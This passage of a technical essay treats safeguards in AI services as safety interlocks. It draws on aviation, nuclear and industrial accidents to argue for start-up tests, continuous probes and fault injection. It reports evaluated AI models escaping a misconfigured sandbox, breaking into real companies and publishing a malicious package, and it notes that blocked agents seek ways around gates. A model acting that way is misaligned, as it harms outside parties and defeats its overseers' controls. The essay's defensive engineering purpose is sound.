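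Holding back a release usually does little harm, because copies of the previous release keep serving users while engineers look for the fault. It does much more harm after a power cut, or when traffic surges and the company needs new copies quickly. The company should therefore keep the last good release ready to start, along with its configuration file and permit.

### When the safeguard can't answer

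A safeguard can also stop responding while users are waiting, and the operator has to decide in advance whether to let their requests through. The designs below differ on this.

GitHub Next's *Canary* (2026) describes a gate, also called Canary, that fails closed. It examines outside material, such as a proposed change to a software package, before a powerful agent reads it. Three language models without tools each vote "harmful" or "harmless" and can return nothing else. Two "harmless" votes let the material through. If missing, malformed or contradictory votes leave no two valid votes in agreement, the gate blocks the material, and the operator can quarantine it or send it to a person.

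Using three voting models makes failing closed less disruptive. If each model independently fails to answer 1% of the time, a gate with one model would block 1% of material for that reason alone. With three, at least two have to fail at once, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The benefit shrinks if all three depend on the same service and fail together.

In a test on 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs, the best group of three cheap models missed four harmful inputs, and a single expensive model missed three. Neither blocked any harmless inputs. The gate can therefore be strict without blocking much legitimate work, but these figures don't measure how often it would block because a model was down.

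*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system that runs a language-model agent for weeks at a time and takes the opposite approach for one check. The check gives a model the incoming text together with a fresh random string, to see whether the text makes the model reveal the string or follow planted instructions. If it does, the system rejects the input. If the model returns an error, the system treats the result as inconclusive and doesn't reject the input for that reason. After three errors in a row, it warns the operator.

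Failing open is easier to justify here because the system has other checks. The system also logged 714 model timeouts in 19 days, and although some may not have affected this check, failing closed could have interrupted the agent often. The alarm is the weak point, because a check that kept failing twice and then working once would skip two-thirds of the inputs without ever triggering it.

Brady also reports that in April 2026 a bug made the system's output gate reject every reply, even single words, until the operator fixed it. A start-up test that included one harmless item would have caught this.

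A gate that keeps rejecting an agent's work may push the agent to look for a way around it. Anthropic warns that agents often try other approaches when they can't complete a task, and may go beyond the intended limits. Ending the agent's task when a monitor is down is therefore safer than refusing one tool call after another.

Microsoft's filter for the OpenAI models it hosts on Azure fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or too slow, the request "still completes without content filtering". The response has the ordinary success code, 200, but includes an error message that the contents are unfiltered. Microsoft advises developers to check for this message.

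A developer who wants to fail closed can discard any reply that contains the error message. But a reply that passes the filter contains no moderation details, so the application has to treat the absence of an error as a pass, whereas an interlock requires positive evidence. A start-up test is simpler, because a prompt that the filter blocks returns the error code 400. If the known-bad prompt returns 200, the service does not start.

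### The case for failing open

Outages are the main argument for failing open. If the company's input filter fails closed and is unavailable 0.1% of the time, the service is down for about 43 minutes a month. If all three safeguards fail closed, are equally reliable and have outages at different times, the service is down for more than two hours a month.

The harm from failing open can look small in comparison. If 30 harmful requests arrive on an average day, about one would arrive during the 43 minutes. A working filter that misses 5% of harmful requests already lets through about 45 a month, so failing open would add only about 2%.

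That argument is convincing for a filter against rude language but much weaker for one against biological weapons, because it assumes that harmful requests arrive at the same rate during an outage as at any other time. Someone who notices that the filter is down can send hundreds of requests in 43 minutes, and someone who discovers that very long inputs make it time out can cause an outage whenever they like. The calculation also assumes that somebody will notice and repair the fault. Anthropic's classifiers were missing from its feedback platforms for eleven months, about 11,000 times as long as 43 minutes.

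The company can avoid many outages by offering a reduced service instead of failing open. If the monitor is down, the assistant can still answer questions but can't send email, run code or search the web. If the input filter fails only on the rating tool, the company can close that tool and let contractors score the replies the next day.

A service that fails its start-up test could also switch to a fallback. This could be a simpler filter that blocks more harmless requests, which users may tolerate for an hour, or a small model that knows too little to help with a weapon. Either fallback creates a new route, which needs to be tested with its own known-bad inputs at start-up so that it isn't tested for the first time during an outage.

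### Overrides that expire

Sometimes an engineer will have a good reason to open the gate without a pass, such as when the test program is broken but the safeguards are fine. If there is no official way to do this, somebody will probably create a workaround. The 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise the motivation to defeat a safety function, and frequent false alarms would strongly motivate people to do so.

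The standard's rule for manual resets is a good model for overrides. The controls must react to a change in the button's signal, so that a button someone has taped down doesn't count as a reset. In software, the equivalent of a taped-down button is a setting such as "skip safety test" that an engineer switches on during an emergency and forgets to switch off. Each override should therefore require a new action and apply to only one start.

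At the hypothetical company, an override could open one route of one release for up to four hours. Two people would have to approve it and give a reason, and the company would notify someone outside their team. When the time ran out, the route would close unless it had passed the test by then. The company should store the override record separately from the safeguard's own log, because Anthropic's flag, which was in effect an override with no expiry, also switched off the logging.

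### A sandbox with an open door

The cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into real systems would also have benefited from a start-up test. In these exercises, a model has to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran the models without its usual misuse classifiers and monitoring to measure what they could do, so safety depended largely on keeping them off the internet. According to the prompts, there was no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environments, had misunderstood each other, and the models could reach the internet.

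Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model gained access to real organisations' systems. In four of them, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 broke into that company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. The earliest incidents were in April, but nobody at Anthropic or Irregular noticed the open access until July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

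An operator can test a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) much as they would test a filter. The known-bad input is an outbound connection, which should fail. Before each run, a script inside the sandbox, with the same permissions as the model's tools, tries to reach a server that the operator owns on the open internet. The script should try both the server's name and its numerical address, and then try a public software registry like the one Mythos 5 used. The operator's server should record no contact from the sandbox.

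A failed connection proves little if the server was down, so a machine outside the sandbox must reach the same server at the same time. The script should also confirm that the one permitted connection, to the model, works. If any of these results is wrong or missing, the run doesn't begin.

In the first incident, the environment had direct internet access, so even the simplest of these attempts would probably have connected. If the test took five seconds, running it before all 141,006 runs would have used about eight days of machine time. The test wouldn't have prevented the escape OpenAI disclosed in July, because that sandbox was sealed and the models broke out through a previously unknown vulnerability.

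Anthropic acknowledged that checking every access path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In August 2026 it asked outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to use sandboxes with no internet access by default, and to verify this "before every evaluation begins". Anthropic follows the same practices internally. This check is close to the test above, but Anthropic doesn't specify how to verify the configuration or whether a failed check must stop the run automatically. Someone could comply by only reading the settings and miss an open path that an attempted connection would probably find.

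For its internal evaluations, Anthropic also added a classifier that watches for a model unexpectedly getting internet access or trying to escape. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, which gives some protection if a path opens after the run starts. Evaluators should also now tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", so that the instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to be open.

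## When to repeat the test

A passed start-up test shows that a safeguard worked at one moment. If somebody changes a setting a minute later and the filter stops blocking, the pass stays on file and the service stays open. The operator therefore has to decide how often to repeat the test and which events should trigger a new one immediately.

In process plants, too, a valve that should shut off a pipeline when the pressure gets too high may stand open for years, and nobody can tell by looking whether it would still close. According to *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, the chance of a hidden failure keeps growing until somebody finds and repairs the failure. Plants therefore carry out proof tests, periodic tests meant to reveal hidden dangerous failures.

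### The chance that a safeguard is dead when needed

Let λ be the average number of latent failures a year (earlier, λ was the number of blocks a month), and let τ be the time between tests in years. If the safeguard worked at the last test, the probability that it has failed by a time *t* afterwards is

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

When λ*t* is below about 0.1, this is very close to λ*t*. The probability therefore rises in a nearly straight line, from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

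λτ/2

If demands arrive at random times, this is also the chance that the safeguard is dead when one arrives.

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, apply the formula to a shutdown system with about 0.014 hidden failures a year. The system is unable to work 0.7% of the time on average if it is tested every year, 1.4% if tested every two years, and 7% if tested every ten. The industry's standard gives a higher safety grade to systems below 1%, so this one would lose a grade if the plant tested it every two years instead of every year.

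The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Failures occur at a constant rate, and λτ is small.
- The test conditions are the same as those of a real demand.
- The test reveals every hidden dangerous failure and doesn't cause new ones.
- Somebody repairs the safeguard promptly and restores it fully.

Rausand and Lundteigen say in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that assuming a perfect test and a perfect repair isn't realistic, but is sometimes realistic enough. Slow repairs matter less with a blocking self-test, because the route stays closed while engineers work on the fault.

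### Faults the test can't find

Plant engineers often can't test everything. HSE gives the example of a canister of explosion-suppressing powder, which a test would destroy. Engineers can't test other parts while the plant is running. Green and Bell add that testers sometimes watch a valve move without checking that it closes completely.

Suppose a test has coverage *C*, so that it reveals a share *C* of latent failures. Those failures last until the next test, on average τ/2. The rest stay hidden until somebody examines the whole safeguard thoroughly, which happens every *T* years, so they last *T*/2 on average. Adding the two groups gives the average probability that the safeguard is dead:

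*C*λτ/2 + (1 − *C*)λ*T*/2

For example, a safeguard might have one latent failure every two years (λ = 0.5) and a full examination every year (*T* = 1).

| Time between tests | 80% coverage | 95% coverage | 100% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 6.7% | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| One week | 5.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| One day | 5.1% | 1.3% | 0.07% |
| One hour | 5.0% | 1.3% | 0.003% |

At 80% coverage, testing daily instead of monthly takes about 30 times as many tests but lowers the figure only from 6.7% to 5.1%. Keeping the test monthly and raising its coverage to 95% lowers the figure from 6.7% to 3.2%. At 80% coverage, faults the test never finds contribute 5%, so more frequent testing cannot bring the figure below that. They account for more than half of the total when tests are less than three months apart.

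The operator can also shorten the time between full examinations. With monthly tests at 80% coverage and a full examination every three months, the figure is 2.9%, which is slightly better than the result of raising coverage to 95%.

Plants often combine a frequent, limited test with a rarer, complete one. Fully closing a large valve may mean stopping production, and stopping and restarting a plant carries its own risks. Engineers can instead move the valve about 15% of the way, which shows that it isn't stuck but not that it would seal the pipe. Rausand and Lundteigen describe two reasons for these partial tests. Some plants add them without changing the full tests, which makes the valve more reliable. Others use them to justify fewer full tests, which saves money but leaves the valve about as reliable as before. An AI company could easily do the same by adding a marker test every few minutes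 and then postponing its next full evaluation.

### Why the formula fits AI safeguards poorly

A filter's code doesn't wear out like a corroding valve. Most of the filter's latent failures probably begin when somebody changes it or something connected to it, so the failure rate is far from constant.

The hypothetical company releases new software about 156 times a year. If one release in 300 silently disabled a safeguard, λ would be about 0.5, as in the table. If the company tests on the first of each month and a release on the second disables the input filter, the filter stays off for about four weeks. A test at every release would find the fault before any user could reach the new version. The formula doesn't capture this advantage, because it treats the 156 tests a year as falling at random moments relative to the failures, which gives an average fault duration of 28 hours.

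Some faults still appear between releases. For example, the filter's access key may expire, or a supplier may update a filter it hosts. The company therefore also needs to run tests at fixed intervals.

Nobody has published λ, the rate of dangerous failures, for an AI safeguard. Process plants can estimate it by counting failures. In an example from Green and Bell, 750 identical devices have 14 dangerous failures in ten years, or one for every 536 years of operation. An AI company may have only three safeguards, and if it changes them often, last year's failures may be of little use for estimating this year's rate.

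The company could at least count how many releases fail the test because of a real fault. But even if all 156 releases in a year pass, the 95% upper bound on the share that break a safeguard is about 2%, or three failures a year, which is six times the rate in the table. The count also leaves out any failure the test can't reveal, such as a missing filter on an unlisted route.

Green and Bell recommend recording how testers found the equipment as well as how they left it. This matters for software too, because if an engineer notices and corrects a wrong threshold just before the daily test, the test passes and the failure goes uncounted.

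### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 crashed immediately after take-off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, movable parts of the wings that provide extra lift at low speed. The aircraft's warning system for this mistake should have sounded when they pushed the throttles forward, but the cockpit recording contains no such warning. Spain's air accident investigators, CIAIAC, could not establish why the system failed (*Report A-032/2008*, 2011).

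Spanair's procedures required a test of the warning only before the first flight of the day. The test was item 49 of 59 on the pre-start checklist. The aircraft had already flown from Barcelona to Madrid that morning, so the crew didn't have to test the warning again. Even if both pilots left the cockpit during a stopover, as this crew did, they only had to check switch positions.

The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, had recommended more frequent tests. After a similar crash in Detroit in 1987, it advised airlines to test the warning before every flight. Boeing later took over the company, and its manual required the test on the first flight of the day and on "through flights", but didn't define that term until 2009. CIAIAC looked at five other European airlines and found that three tested the warning before every flight. After the crash, the FAA, the US aviation regulator, issued an alert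 quoting its European counterpart's concern that at some airlines "the check is performed less frequently" than the manufacturer had intended.

A fault earlier that day could also have prompted a test. About an hour before the crash, the crew had taxied to the runway and turned back because the reading from an air-temperature probe was far too high, eventually reaching 104 °C. The probe's heater, which should run only in flight, was on. Mechanics cut the power to the heater and released the aircraft.

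On the ground, the same relay switches off the heater and switches on the take-off warning, so a single fault could have caused both problems. The mechanics didn't know about this connection, and the rules they used to release the aircraft didn't require them to test the warning.

CIAIAC could not show that the relay was to blame. Laboratory tests found that the heater's contacts had stuck together at some point, but that fault would not have disabled the warning. Still, CIAIAC concluded that a test before the flight would have increased the chance of finding the problem. This seems right, because Boeing knew of 19 cases between 2000 and 2008 in which the warning failed its pre-flight test, and replacing the relay solved 17 of them.

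### Tests before every flight and after every repair

In October 2008, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines in the European Union to test the warning on these aircraft before every flight. Spanair changed its checklist to comply and also began requiring the full set of system tests after any maintenance. Either rule would have required a test before the accident flight, which followed maintenance.

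CIAIAC recommended that the FAA make the test mandatory too. The FAA replied that the manufacturer's operating manuals already included it. CIAIAC found this unsatisfactory because airlines elsewhere could treat those manuals as advice. Thomasnet's *NTSB makes safety recommendations to FAA* reports that the NTSB, the US accident investigator, also asked the FAA in 2009 to require a test before every flight.

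A required test only helps if people run it. In June 2007, the crew of an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote without extending the flaps and slats, and again no warning sounded. The aircraft rolled 63 degrees to one side and 60 degrees to the other before the pilots regained control and landed. None of the 146 people on board were hurt. CIAIAC's *Report IN-022/2007* (2009) found that the airline's checklists required the crew to test the warning before every flight, but they had skipped the test that morning in Madrid and again in Lanzarote.

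The warning was off because mechanics had opened a circuit breaker to check some exterior lights overnight and forgotten to close it. The open breaker made the aircraft's systems behave as if it were flying. The formula leaves out this kind of fault because it assumes that testing doesn't cause new failures. An AI company could make the same mistake by leaving its stand-in model connected after a test.

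A safeguard also needs a new test after a repair. After a 1988 crash in Dallas in which a Boeing 727's take-off warning failed, the NTSB pointed out that mechanics who replace one part without testing the rest of the system may leave the real fault in place.

A passed test doesn't always mean an earlier fault is gone. In July 2009, another Spanair crew noticed a high temperature reading while taxiing in Palma de Mallorca. They tested the take-off warning, and it failed. They then checked the flaps and slats themselves and flew to Barcelona, although the rules didn't allow a flight with the warning out of order. Mechanics there tested the warning again and found nothing wrong. They replaced the relay anyway, and the high readings stopped.

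An interlock would have kept that aircraft in Palma. The case also shows why a failed test should stay on record until somebody finds the cause, even if the next test passes. If the hypothetical company's input filter misses a marker at 10:00 and blocks it at 10:05, the fault may well be intermittent.

### A schedule for the hypothetical service

The company can repeat the tests both after particular events and at fixed intervals. The "full set" below means the 14 markers and the 100 harmful and harmless items.

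| When | What the company tests |
|---|---|
| A copy of the software starts | The full set on the first copy of a release, and the markers on later copies |
| Somebody changes the model, a filter, the monitor or a threshold | The full set, plus the 5,000 harmless requests after retraining a filter or updating the monitor |
| The developer interface gets a new request format | Four new marker tests, then the full set with some items in the new format |
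| Somebody edits the exemption list | The markers on every route, from accounts that the safeguards should still cover |
| A supplier updates a hosted safeguard | The full set |
| Engineers repair a fault, or an override ends | The full set |
| Every five minutes | One marker test on each running copy |
| Every day | The full set on one running copy |
| Every three months | A full examination |

The permits from the previous section keep a new copy closed until its versions have passed. But some software reloads its configuration file without restarting, so the router should also check which versions each running copy has loaded, perhaps once a minute, and close any copy whose versions no longer match its permit.

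A new model won't change the scores of the company's text filters, but it still needs a test. For example, it may write its tool calls in a form that the monitor can't read. A safeguard based on an activation probe would also need its threshold rechecked.

A new request format needs one more test of the input filter, two of the output filter (for streamed and whole replies) and one of the monitor. This raises the total from 14 tests to 18. The new format should stay closed to customers until it passes all four tests, but they can keep using the old formats.

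Exemption lists are easy to overlook because they often sit in a database, so adding an account doesn't change the configuration file's fingerprint. Suppose the company means to exempt one vetted laboratory from the biology filter, but an engineer enters the email domain of the whole university. This also exempts 40,000 students, yet a test from an unrelated public account would still pass. The company should also test an account that closely resembles the new entry but shouldn't be exempt, such as one at the same university outside the laboratory. The permit should include the list's version number, so that no edit can take effect without a new test.

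The daily test is mainly for faults that the company's own changes didn't cause. It needn't produce many false alarms. The filters should give the same results if nothing has changed since yesterday, but the monitor is less predictable. If it blocks each harmful action with a probability of 99%, it will fail to block more than two of the 60 it is tested on about 2% of the time, or on about eight days a year. On those days the company can turn off email, code and web search while someone investigates, and keep the rest of the assistant running.

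For the full examination, the company should trace its routes and compare the request counts again. It should also send the filters several hundred new harmful requests that nobody has screened. The full examination takes days of skilled work, so the company can't realistically do it every week.

The formula also works for three levels of testing. Suppose the markers reveal 60% of latent failures, the daily test reveals another 30%, and the quarterly examination reveals the last 10%. With λ = 0.5, a safeguard would be dead about 0.65% of the time, almost entirely because of failures that only the quarterly examination reveals. If the company did that examination only once a year, the figure would rise to 2.5%, however often it ran the markers. These percentages are only guesses until the company measures its coverage by breaking the safeguards on purpose.

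### Continuous probes and missing alerts

Testing before every flight can't catch a fault that appears after the test. In the Detroit crash, which killed 156 people, the take-off warning had no electrical power, according to the FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9*. But the NTSB reported that a pilot who had travelled in the cockpit testified that the warning had worked at an earlier stop, and the unit's fault light showed no failure of its internal self-test.

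After the Spanair crash, CIAIAC recommended that the takeoff configuration warning should either keep working after any single failure or clearly alert the crew when it stops working. The FAA and EASA replied that newer designs were already reliable enough. CIAIAC wanted evidence that this was true of all new designs and would remain so.

An AI service can get closer to this goal because it can run tests while it is working. A continuous probe is a small test request that a program repeatedly sends to a live service. For the hypothetical company, the request would contain a marker, so the probe could run all day without putting dangerous text in the logs.

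The output filter is harder to test this way, because the input filter would block the marker before the model could repeat it. On a live service, the test program can send the marker in two halves and ask the real model to join them, so that the complete marker appears only in the reply. If the model fails to join the halves, the result is invalid, and the program should repeat the test instead of counting the missing marker as a block.

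For a safeguard that only raises alerts, the test must also check that each alert arrives. A missing-alert alarm does this with a separate program, the watcher, which calls an engineer if an alert with a particular test number hasn't arrived by a particular time. An ordinary alarm goes off only when a message comes in, so it stays quiet if the monitor crashes or somebody sets up a rule that discards the monitor's alerts.

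Frequent test alerts make silence a useful sign of a fault. If real demands arrive once in ten months, a month without an alert is almost no evidence of a fault, but if a test alert is due every five minutes, ten minutes without one is enough reason to call somebody. A missing-alert alarm on Anthropic's feedback platforms would probably have gone off on the first day of the eleven-month gap, if somebody had listed the platforms as a route.

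The watcher should follow a fixed timetable. If it waits for the test program to announce each request, a crash of the test program will stop both. The watcher should also run on a different machine from the safeguards and reach engineers through a separate messaging service, so that one outage doesn't stop both the alerts and the watcher's alarm about them.

Occasional network errors will cause false alarms. Suppose the service runs 20 copies, each copy gets one marker test every five minutes, and a healthy system gives the expected result 99.9% of the time. About six of the 5,760 daily tests will then fail by chance. If the program immediately repeats each failed test on the same copy and raises the alarm only after a second failure, there will be about two false alarms a year, assuming the errors are independent. A dead safeguard will fail both times. The company should still record single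 failures, because several on one copy may point to an intermittent fault like the one in Palma.

An engineer may be asleep or ignore the call, so the permits should also expire. Each copy's permit could last 90 minutes, and the test program would renew it whenever the copy passed all 14 marker tests. If the tests stopped, the routes would close automatically. The company would then want a backup test program, because otherwise one crash could shut down the whole service.

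### Services that rarely restart

Some services run for months without a restart. If a service restarts once a year and runs its self-test only then, λτ is 0.5, which is too large for the simple formula. The safeguard would not be working about 21% of the time, which is the exact average of 1 − e^(−λ*t*) over the year.

The company could restart one of its 20 copies each working day, which would put all of them through the start-up test every four weeks. It could also stop sending users to one copy, run the full set on it and then return it to service without a restart. The daily test in the schedule works this way.

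Testing a long-running copy and testing a newly started one reveal different faults. A copy that has run since January may still use January's exemption list, even though somebody corrected the list in March. Testing a new copy would not reveal this, because it loads the corrected list. But if somebody damages the filter's settings file in March, the old copy may keep working with the settings in its memory. The damage then shows up only at the next restart, perhaps during an outage, when the company urgently needs new copies. It therefore makes sense to test a long-running copy as it is and also to start a spare copy regularly from the current files.

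The tests also need to reach each copy separately. If the router picks a copy at random for each request and the filter has failed on one of 20 copies, each marker has only a 5% chance of reaching the broken one. With one marker every five minutes, it would take almost five hours to have a 95% chance of finding the fault. Requiring two failures in a row would take much longer, because two consecutive markers would have to reach the broken copy by chance.

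The test program should therefore name the copy that each marker must go to. If every copy moves to the next test every five minutes, each copy completes the list of 14 tests in 70 minutes. If the 20 copies' starting points also cover the whole list, every test runs on at least one copy in each five-minute period, so a fault that affects all the copies shows up quickly.

An agent's session can outlast several releases. If the software reads the monitor's settings only at the start of a session, an agent that begins a task on Monday may still be working under Monday's settings on Friday, even while new sessions pass every test. Machine controls test themselves before each hazardous movement, and the company could do something similar. Before the agent deletes files or sends a batch of emails, the test program would send a marked tool call through the same session, and the agent could continue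 only if the monitor blocked that call.

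## Checking that the self-test can fail

If the hypothetical company's input filter has passed 500 start-up tests in a row, either the filter has worked every time or the test cannot fail, and the results look the same in both cases. The most direct way to find out is to break the filter on purpose and see whether the test fails.

Engineers check that a self-test can fail by introducing a fault on purpose, which they call fault injection. The tester runs the self-test on a healthy system, introduces one known fault and runs the test again, then removes the fault and runs the test a third time. The results should be a pass, a fail and a pass. Without the first run, a test that was already failing for some other reason would seem to have caught the fault. The third run shows that the tester has put everything back.

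### How chips test themselves

Many chips contain extra circuits that test the rest of the chip, often when the power comes on. This built-in self-test usually has four steps:

1. A generator produces a long sequence of input patterns that look random but are the same every time.
2. The circuit under test processes each pattern.
3. A register mixes all the outputs into one short number, called a signature.
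4. The chip compares the signature with the one its designers calculated for a healthy circuit.

Storing the right answer to each of a million patterns would take a lot of memory, while a signature may need only 32 bits. However, a faulty circuit can produce the right signature by chance.

Suppose the circuit's whole output is *L* bits long and the signature has *n* bits. There are 2^*L* possible outputs, and if the register spreads them evenly, 2^(*L* − *n*) of them share the correct signature. One of these is the correct output and the rest are wrong. If every wrong output is equally likely, the chance that a faulty circuit passes is

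(2^(*L* − *n*) − 1) / (2^*L* − 1) ≈ 2^(−*n*)

That is about one in 65,536 for a 16-bit signature and one in 4.3 billion for a 32-bit one. Real faults make some wrong outputs more likely than others, so the formula is only approximate.

The company's count of blocked items is a much cruder signature. A filter that misses item 7 in one release and item 31 in the next scores 49 out of 50 both times, even though its behavior has changed. The company should therefore store the verdict on every item and compare it with the verdict from the last release.

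A self-test can also miss a fault if none of its input patterns triggers it. Designers often model faults as wires stuck at 0 or 1. An AND gate outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1, so if its output is stuck at 0, only the all-1s pattern reveals the fault. For a gate with 32 inputs, a million random patterns have only about a 0.02% chance of including that pattern, so designers add it deliberately. Ordinary requests are similarly unlikely to reveal that a biology filter has stopped working.

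To measure fault coverage, designers list possible faults, simulate each in turn and count how many change the signature. If 9,700 of 10,000 do, the coverage is 97%. The figure applies only to the listed faults, and the list may leave out signals that arrive late or neighbouring wires that touch.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing applies the same idea to software. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the program's tests on every mutant. A test that fails has "killed" that mutant. A mutant that survives usually points to something the tests don't check.

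Suppose a server blocks any request with a harm score of 0.5 or more. If a mutation-testing tool changes "0.5 or more" to "less than 0.5", the server will let harmful requests through, and a test with almost any known-bad input will catch the change. If the tool changes 0.5 to 0.9, the test needs an input that scores at least 0.5 but less than 0.9. If the tool deletes the line that writes the log entry, a test will catch the change only if it reads the log.

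Some changes don't affect what the program does. For example, changing "0.5 or more" to "more than 0.5" has no effect if the filter never gives a score of exactly 0.5. Testers call these equivalent mutants and leave them out of the mutation score, the share of the remaining mutants that the tests kill. If a tool makes 40 mutants, four are equivalent and the tests kill 27, the score is 27/36, or 75%.

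Mutation tools mostly change code, but many faults in AI safeguards are in settings, account lists and the connections between programs. So the company also needs its own list of faults to introduce deliberately.

### Spoiling an answer in OpenSSL

OpenSSL's cryptographic module refuses to work if a start-up test fails, and testers can check this by forcing a failure. According to OpenSSL's *OSSL_PROVIDER-FIPS*, a program can supply a callback, which is a function that the module runs during each self-test, and the callback can make any of the tests fail.

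The module's OpenSSL source code first computes the answer correctly. If the callback returns zero, the code then corrupts a byte of that answer before comparing it with the stored one. The comparison fails, the module enters its error state, and it no longer counts as running. To complete the check, the tester should then try to encrypt something and confirm that this returns an error. If the encryption works, somebody may have built the module without its start-up tests.

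This method tests the comparison and everything after it, but not whether the stored question would reveal a broken algorithm. The equivalent for an AI filter is to change one result from "blocked" to "allowed" before the test program reads it. The gate should then stay closed. Checking whether the test items can detect a broken filter requires breaking the filter itself.

Leaving the callback in the finished product is fairly safe because it can corrupt a correct answer but has almost no chance of fixing a wrong one. The company should likewise design its own test controls so that they can force a self-test to fail but can never make a failing test pass.

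Sometimes the planned fault never happens. OpenSSL's installation command has options for corrupting a chosen test, but according to the OpenSSL manual, they have no effect if the computer's settings load the module automatically. The module then tests itself before the command can set up its callback, so the tester sees a pass and may wrongly conclude that the self-test can't detect the fault. After raising a filter's threshold, the company's engineers should therefore read the value back from the running filter before they start the test.

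### A working backup at Salem

In February 1983, the automatic shutdown failed twice in four days at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The first time, nobody noticed.

Electric power held up the reactor's control rods. It ran through two breakers in series, so opening either one would drop the rods into the core and stop the reaction, which engineers call a trip. Two devices could open each breaker. The undervoltage device was meant to open it when the device's voltage was cut off, and the shunt coil when the coil received power. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Bulletin 83-01*, automatic signals at some plants went only to the undervoltage device, while the manual signal went to both.

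On 22 February, with the reactor at 20% power, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a trip signal. Both undervoltage devices jammed, and neither breaker opened. The operators had seen the level falling and tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later. The manual trip worked because its switch also powered the shunt coils. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, investigators concentrated on the reasons for the manual trip and missed the failure of the automatic one.

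The plant started up again, and on 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers failed in the same way. This time 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped the reactor. The longer delay made the failure obvious, and the review that followed uncovered the earlier one.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* cites the NRC's finding that control room indications and computer data from 22 February, the day of the first event, showed that the breakers had not opened. The NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000. It later estimated that each event had about a 0.23% chance of damaging the reactor core.

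The second breaker gave less protection than an independent one would have, because both failed for the same reason. In its analysis, the NRC normally puts the chance that one breaker fails at 0.15%, and the chance that the second then fails too at 19%. The chance that both fail is therefore about 0.03%, more than 100 times what it would be if they failed independently. Two AI filters that share text-extraction code, like the LiteLLM guardrails, can likewise both fail because of a single fault in that code.

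### Testing one safeguard at a time

A test can hide a failure in the same way Salem's manual trip did. At the St. Lucie plant in Florida in 1980, four breakers didn't open promptly when they lost voltage, because their undervoltage devices were out of adjustment. The plant's routine test operated the undervoltage device and the shunt coil together, so a breaker could pass with only one of them working. The NRC's *IE Circular No. 81-12, Inadequate Periodic Test Procedure of PWR Protection System* (July 1981) recommended that other plants test each device separately and check that the breaker opens, but it didn't require them to reply.

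Westinghouse, which designed Salem's protection system, opposed separate tests of the shunt coil. In an April 1982 letter, it told the NRC that its safety analyses didn't rely on the coil, and that the tests would be a burden "with no safety benefit". It also argued that rewiring a reliable system for the tests could damage it. Rosa, in *Independent Verification of the Operability of Reactor Trip Breaker*, replied for the NRC that nobody could call the coil reliable without testing it separately. Ten months after Westinghouse's letter, the shunt coils shut down the reactor at Salem after the undervoltage devices failed.

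Separate tests might not have prevented those failures. *Corrective Action Program Related to Reactor Trip Breaker Failures* (1983), by the plant's owner, PSE&G, lists routine tests that already used each device on its own, apparently every two months for the undervoltage device. The owner blamed poor lubrication, but when its laboratory tested one of the devices removed from the breakers, it worked every time. A device with an intermittent fault like this can easily pass a single test. The clearest warnings were two earlier occasions when one of the plant's breakers had failed to open automatically.

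After Salem, the NRC acted on several of these weaknesses:

- Pressurised-water plants with other types of breaker had five days to test the undervoltage device separately, unless they had done so recently, under another NRC bulletin.
- The NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983) called for automatic signals to operate the shunt coil too. Plants also had to understand the cause of any unplanned shutdown, and how the safety equipment had responded, before restarting.
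- In the NRC's *Technical Specifications for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 4.3* (1985), the regulator asked plants with Westinghouse reactors to write separate tests of both devices into their operating rules. If one device failed, the plant had 48 hours to repair it before it had to treat the whole breaker as out of order.
- The same rules required separate tests of the manual switch's two circuits. Testers measuring the voltage to the shunt coil had to block the automatic signal first, because it could supply the same voltage.

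At Salem, the owner also required the manufacturer to test each new undervoltage device 25 times before delivery, and its own staff to test it ten more times after installation. Even 25 independent trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

In its 1990 *Safety Evaluation Report, Generic Letter 83-28, Item 4.5.3*, the NRC noted that testing can't detect some failures. It also calculated that testing weekly instead of monthly would reduce the chance of a failure by less than a factor of four, and said the extra tests could wear out the equipment.

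For the company, separate testing means that no other safeguard can make up for a failure in the one under test. The company can also copy the rule about unplanned shutdowns. When the output filter blocks a reply to a plainly harmful request, the user is protected, but an engineer should still find out why the input filter let the request through.

### The test lever at Buncefield

Westinghouse reasonably worried that a test can damage a safeguard. At the Buncefield oil depot in England, the way people tested a switch could leave it disabled.

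On the night of 10 December 2005, petrol was flowing into Tank 912. At 3:05 the next morning, the tank's gauge stuck, so the alarms that relied on it couldn't sound. A separate high-level switch should have sounded an alarm and closed the valves, but did neither. Petrol began to overflow at about 5:37, and more than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded at around 6:00. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

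The switch had a lever with three positions, which the official report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes:

- **Horizontal:** the normal position. Rising petrol would lift the tank's floating lid, which would raise a weight and trigger the switch.
- **Raised:** the test position. The lever triggered the switch as if the tank were full.
- **Lowered:** a test position for tanks where the switch was installed to detect low levels. On Tank 912, it disabled the switch.

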